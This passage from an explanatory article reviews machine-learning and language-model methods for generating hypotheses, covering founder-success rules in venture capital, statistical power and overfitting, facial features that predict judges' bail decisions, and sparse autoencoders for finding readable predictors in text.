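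The final system had a precision of 37.5 per cent and an $F_{0.5}$ of 25.0 per cent. Mahesh and colleagues write that it outperforms GPT-4o, which is true of precision, but their table gives GPT-4o a slightly higher $F_{0.5}$ of 25.7 per cent. The first 30 rules alone had an $F_{0.5}$ of 27.7 per cent. The final figures also seem to contain an error. The reported recall of 16.3 per cent would give an $F_{0.5}$ of 29.8 per cent, and an $F_{0.5}$ of 25.0 per cent would need a recall of about 10.7 per cent.

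A more serious problem is that the researchers used all 4,500 founders to choose which rules to keep. They held some founders back only when they tested the formula that combined the rules. They therefore tested the formula on founders whose data they had already used to choose the rules, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new founders.

### How many founders one rule needs

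For a single rule, the number of matching founders needed for 80 per cent power at the two-sided 5 per cent level is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the base rate and $p_1$ is the success rate among founders who match the rule. If the base rate is 9 per cent, showing that a rule doubles it takes about 97 matching founders. At the realistic rate of 1.9 per cent, it takes about 509. If the rule fits only 3 per cent of founders, the investor needs records of about 3,200 founders in the first case and 17,000 in the second.

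Employers can test a rule more easily if good outcomes are common. Suppose half of all hires do well, but 70 per cent of those who match a rule do. An employer needs only about 47 matching hires to show the difference.

Testing many rules requires a larger sample. If all 60 of the code-based rules had been useless, about three would have passed at the 5 per cent level by luck. 40 passed, so most of them probably reflect something real in the data, but the researchers can't tell which ones passed by luck. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of rules. For 60 rules, this raises the number of founders needed from 97 to just over 200, and from 509 to about 1,055. The count should also include every rule that anyone tried and dropped, which matters here because Mahesh and colleagues experimented with other prompts and longer lists of rules.

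Their most impressive rule picks founders of security companies who have held technical security jobs. These founders succeeded 6.5 times as often as average. But the rule covers about 17 founders, or 0.38 per cent of the data, and about 10 of them succeeded. Four of the top five rules from the second round, including this one, fall below the researchers' own minimum coverage of 1 per cent.

The rule may be right, but it still has to be tested on new founders because it was not chosen in advance. Of the 17 founders it covers, 10 succeeded. A useless rule chosen in advance would do this well less than once in a million tries. But suppose five of those ten were among the examples the model read before writing the rule. Without them, the rule has 5 successes among 12 founders. If 60 useless rules each covered 12 founders, there would be a 15 per cent chance that at least one did as well.

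### A scorecard at the real success rate

*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used one set of founders to generate rules and another to test them. GPT-4o-mini read about small groups of successful and unsuccessful founders and wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether the founder had held a senior executive post at an earlier start-up. It produced 240 usable questions, which the researchers cut to 62 by removing those with similar meanings. They tested the questions on 8,204 other founders, of whom 158 (1.9 per cent) had succeeded.

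The finished scorecard simply counts the yes answers. A typical version has eight questions and recommends founders with at least six. These are its results beside the earlier ones:

| System | Base rate | Precision | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on VCBench | 9% | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| Code-based rules, first 30 | 9% | 30.6% | 27.7% |
| Code-based rules, both rounds | 9% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rule Forest | 1.9% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
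| Rule Forest with expert questions | 1.9% | 16.4% | 12.5% |

The lower scores for Rule Forest don't mean that its questions are worse. A system that recommended everyone would have an $F_{0.5}$ of 11.0 per cent at a base rate of 9 per cent, but only 2.4 at 1.9. Precision also depends on the base rate:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\text{share of successes picked}}{\text{share of failures picked}}\times\frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}}$$

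If the code-based rules kept picking the same shares of successes and failures, their 37.5 per cent would fall to about 10.5 per cent at the real base rate, almost the same as Rule Forest's figure.

Rule Forest would shortlist about 120 of the 8,204 founders, and about 13 of them would succeed. An investor choosing at random would have to review about 660 founders to find that many. That difference would be valuable, but 13 successes are too few to rank similar methods. Griffin and colleagues could not show that the scorecard was more accurate than o3 judging founders directly, or than a formula that gave each question its own weight. Replacing eight questions with ones from an experienced investor raised precision to 16.4 per cent, but the interval for the gain runs from −0.7 to 13.5 percentage points.

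Counting did have one clear advantage over weighting, in that its list of questions changed less with the data. When the researchers reduced the data to 15 successes, two weighted formulas fitted to different parts of the data shared on average only 13 per cent of their questions, while two scorecards shared 51 per cent. An investor who wants to learn from the list needs it to stay roughly the same when a few founders in the data change.

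Even so, showing that a scorecard works doesn't show that each question on it does. Suppose the answer to one question is yes for a tenth of the founders, or about 820 people. That would be enough people to test for a doubling of the success rate if this were the only question, but correcting for 62 questions raises the number needed to about 1,060.

The yes and no answers also come from a language model that reads each profile, and nobody has checked them independently. If the model can identify a founder, it might answer yes to "strong personal brand" because of its training data rather than the profile.

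All five venture capital papers have several authors who work at Vela, an investment firm, and so have a commercial interest in showing that such systems work. The papers do report many of the limitations, and the Rule Forest data and code are published.

### A pattern in judges' decisions

In venture capital, the language model mostly proposed things investors already believe, such as the value of an earlier sale. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) looked for a pattern that nobody had named. It studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend.

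They trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from only the defendant's police photograph. Given one jailed and one released defendant, it rated the jailed one as more likely to be jailed 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is modest, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that a model with all the available data could predict.

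Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained just 22.3 per cent of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, which suggests that it did more than rediscover known biases. Paid participants who guessed the judges' decisions from photographs did only slightly better than chance, and their guesses didn't account for the algorithm's success either.

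The researchers generated artificial faces to find out what else the algorithm had detected. They gradually altered a face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while changing as little else as possible. This gave them pairs of similar faces with very different predictions. Two real photographs would have differed in too many irrelevant ways.

To avoid reading their own ideas into the pairs, the researchers asked online participants to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail, and told them whether they were right. Accuracy began slightly above 50 per cent and rose to nearly 70. The participants then described the difference in their own words. More than 30 per cent of them said that one face looked better groomed, according to Bocconi University.

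Other people then rated real photographs for grooming without seeing the algorithm's predictions. Their ratings correlated with both the predictions and the judges' decisions. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the quarters of defendants rated highest and lowest for grooming, and by 7 points for heavy faces. Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

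Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 arrests and didn't look at them until a journal had accepted the article. The main findings were similar in these data. This is a much stronger test than any of the venture capital rules has had, because nobody could adjust the claims to fit the new cases. Some of the arrests came from the six months after the training data ended, when judges jailed 15 per cent of defendants, down from about 23.

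Like the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, the participants studied examples without an explanation. But they also had to name what they had learned, which gave the researchers a claim to test on other data. This limits the method to patterns that people can name, so it will miss any pattern that doesn't match an idea they already have.

The method also worked partly because the researchers were predicting decisions rather than results, and the court records include the judge's decision about every defendant. An employer could use the method to find out what its recruiters respond to, but learning whom they should hire would be much harder, because the employer has no results for the people it rejected.

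### Readable predictors from text

Most of the material in hiring and investment is text rather than photographs. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to find readable predictors in large collections of text. They start with embeddings, which here turn each text into 1,536 numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A small network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding $e$ as a new list $z$ in which only a few entries are not zero, then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

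$$z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The network learns the numbers in the $W$s and $b$s. TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Training makes the rebuilt $\hat e$ as close as possible to $e$. Because the network can use only a few entries for each text, many entries each come to represent one recognisable idea, such as a complaint about food safety.

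A statistical procedure then selects the entries that best predict the outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Finally, a language model reads texts in which a selected entry is active and describes what they have in common. Two of the resulting hypotheses were that headlines that mention surprise or shock get more clicks and that headlines with a question for the reader get fewer. Across headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods.

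The description may not match the entry exactly, so the researchers worked out how much a mismatch could matter. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a feature. Then

$$S_{\text{description}}\ge S_{\text{entry}}-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min\bigl(\Pr[\text{description absent}],\Pr[\text{entry inactive}]\bigr)}$$

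Precision is now the share of texts matching the description that have the entry active, and recall is the share of texts with the entry active that match the description. Suppose an entry is active in 5 per cent of headlines and raises the chance of a click by 20 percentage points. If precision and recall are both 95 per cent, the chance of a click must be at least 14.7 points higher for headlines that match the description than for those that don't. If both are 80 per cent, the formula doesn't guarantee any difference. The description may still predict clicks well, but somebody has to test it directly.

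Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results in other uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing large sets of machine-generated hypotheses with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. This matters for employers, who could generate thousands of hypotheses from their old interview notes but may have only a few hundred hires to test them on.

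### A predictor may not be a cause

One restaurant hypothesis was that reviews mentioning plans to return have higher ratings. This is true, but customers plan to return because the meal was good, so persuading them to write "I'll be back" would not improve the food.

The founder rules have a less obvious version of this problem. One of the code-based rules picks founders who have worked in venture capital or private equity, and they succeeded 2.35 times as often as average. These founders may have learned how to run a company, or they may just know more investors. Because raising more than $500 million counts as success in these data, the rule may partly predict who will raise money rather than who will build a good business.

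An investor who only wants to pick founders may not care about the cause, as long as the pattern continues. But the cause matters to a founder deciding whether to first spend two years at a venture capital firm, because doing so will help only if the experience itself makes a difference.

An experiment can separate cause from correlation when researchers can vary the factor themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed participants invented cases, each with a criminal record and a photograph randomly altered to make the defendant look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. Participants acting as judges were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This suggests that appearance affects such decisions, but the participants weren't real judges, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that it affects decisions in court. Researchers can't randomly give founders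 an earlier successful company, so the rule about earlier success is likely to remain a correlation.

### Rules can expire

Most founders in VCBench started their companies between 2010 and 2018, and the researchers waited eight years before counting a company as a failure. An investor who adopts a rule in 2026 therefore cannot fully test it on new companies until about 2034. The security rule may reflect a period when security companies did unusually well, and be of little use for judging founders starting companies now.

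Rule Forest's random splits can't reveal this, because they put founders from the same years into both the groups used to select questions and the groups used to test them. An investor could instead choose rules using companies founded before 2014 and test them on later ones. Even this test would not be completely fresh, because the language model that writes the rules was probably trained on text about which kinds of companies succeeded in the later years.

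Investors can also change a rule's value by using it. If many firms compete for founders who have sold a company before, those founders can charge more for a stake. They might still succeed as often while their investors earn less. Griffin and colleagues accept that their results measure how well the scorecard screens founders rather than how much an investor would earn.

### True predictors that people should not use

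Some confirmed predictors of a decision are bad reasons for it. A defendant's grooming helps predict whether a judge will jail them, but this finding should be used to correct judges rather than to advise new ones. An employer that trained a model on its recruiters' past choices might find a similar pattern, and would do better to warn the recruiters than to build the pattern into its screening software.

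The university rule is harder to judge. Founders from the top ten universities succeeded 2.18 times as often as average in the VCBench data. But admission to these universities depends partly on family background, and their graduates may find it easier to raise money regardless of ability. By the published figures, an investor who funded only these graduates would also miss about three-quarters of the successful founders.

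Griffin and colleagues warn that rules like this may stand in for protected characteristics such as race or sex, and argue that an expert can at least find and remove them when they are readable. That is an advantage over an opaque score, but removing the university question may not remove its influence, because questions about advanced degrees, senior jobs and media coverage may favour many of the same people. The investor would have to compare each group's share of the shortlist before and after the change, and count how many successful founders the new scorecard misses.
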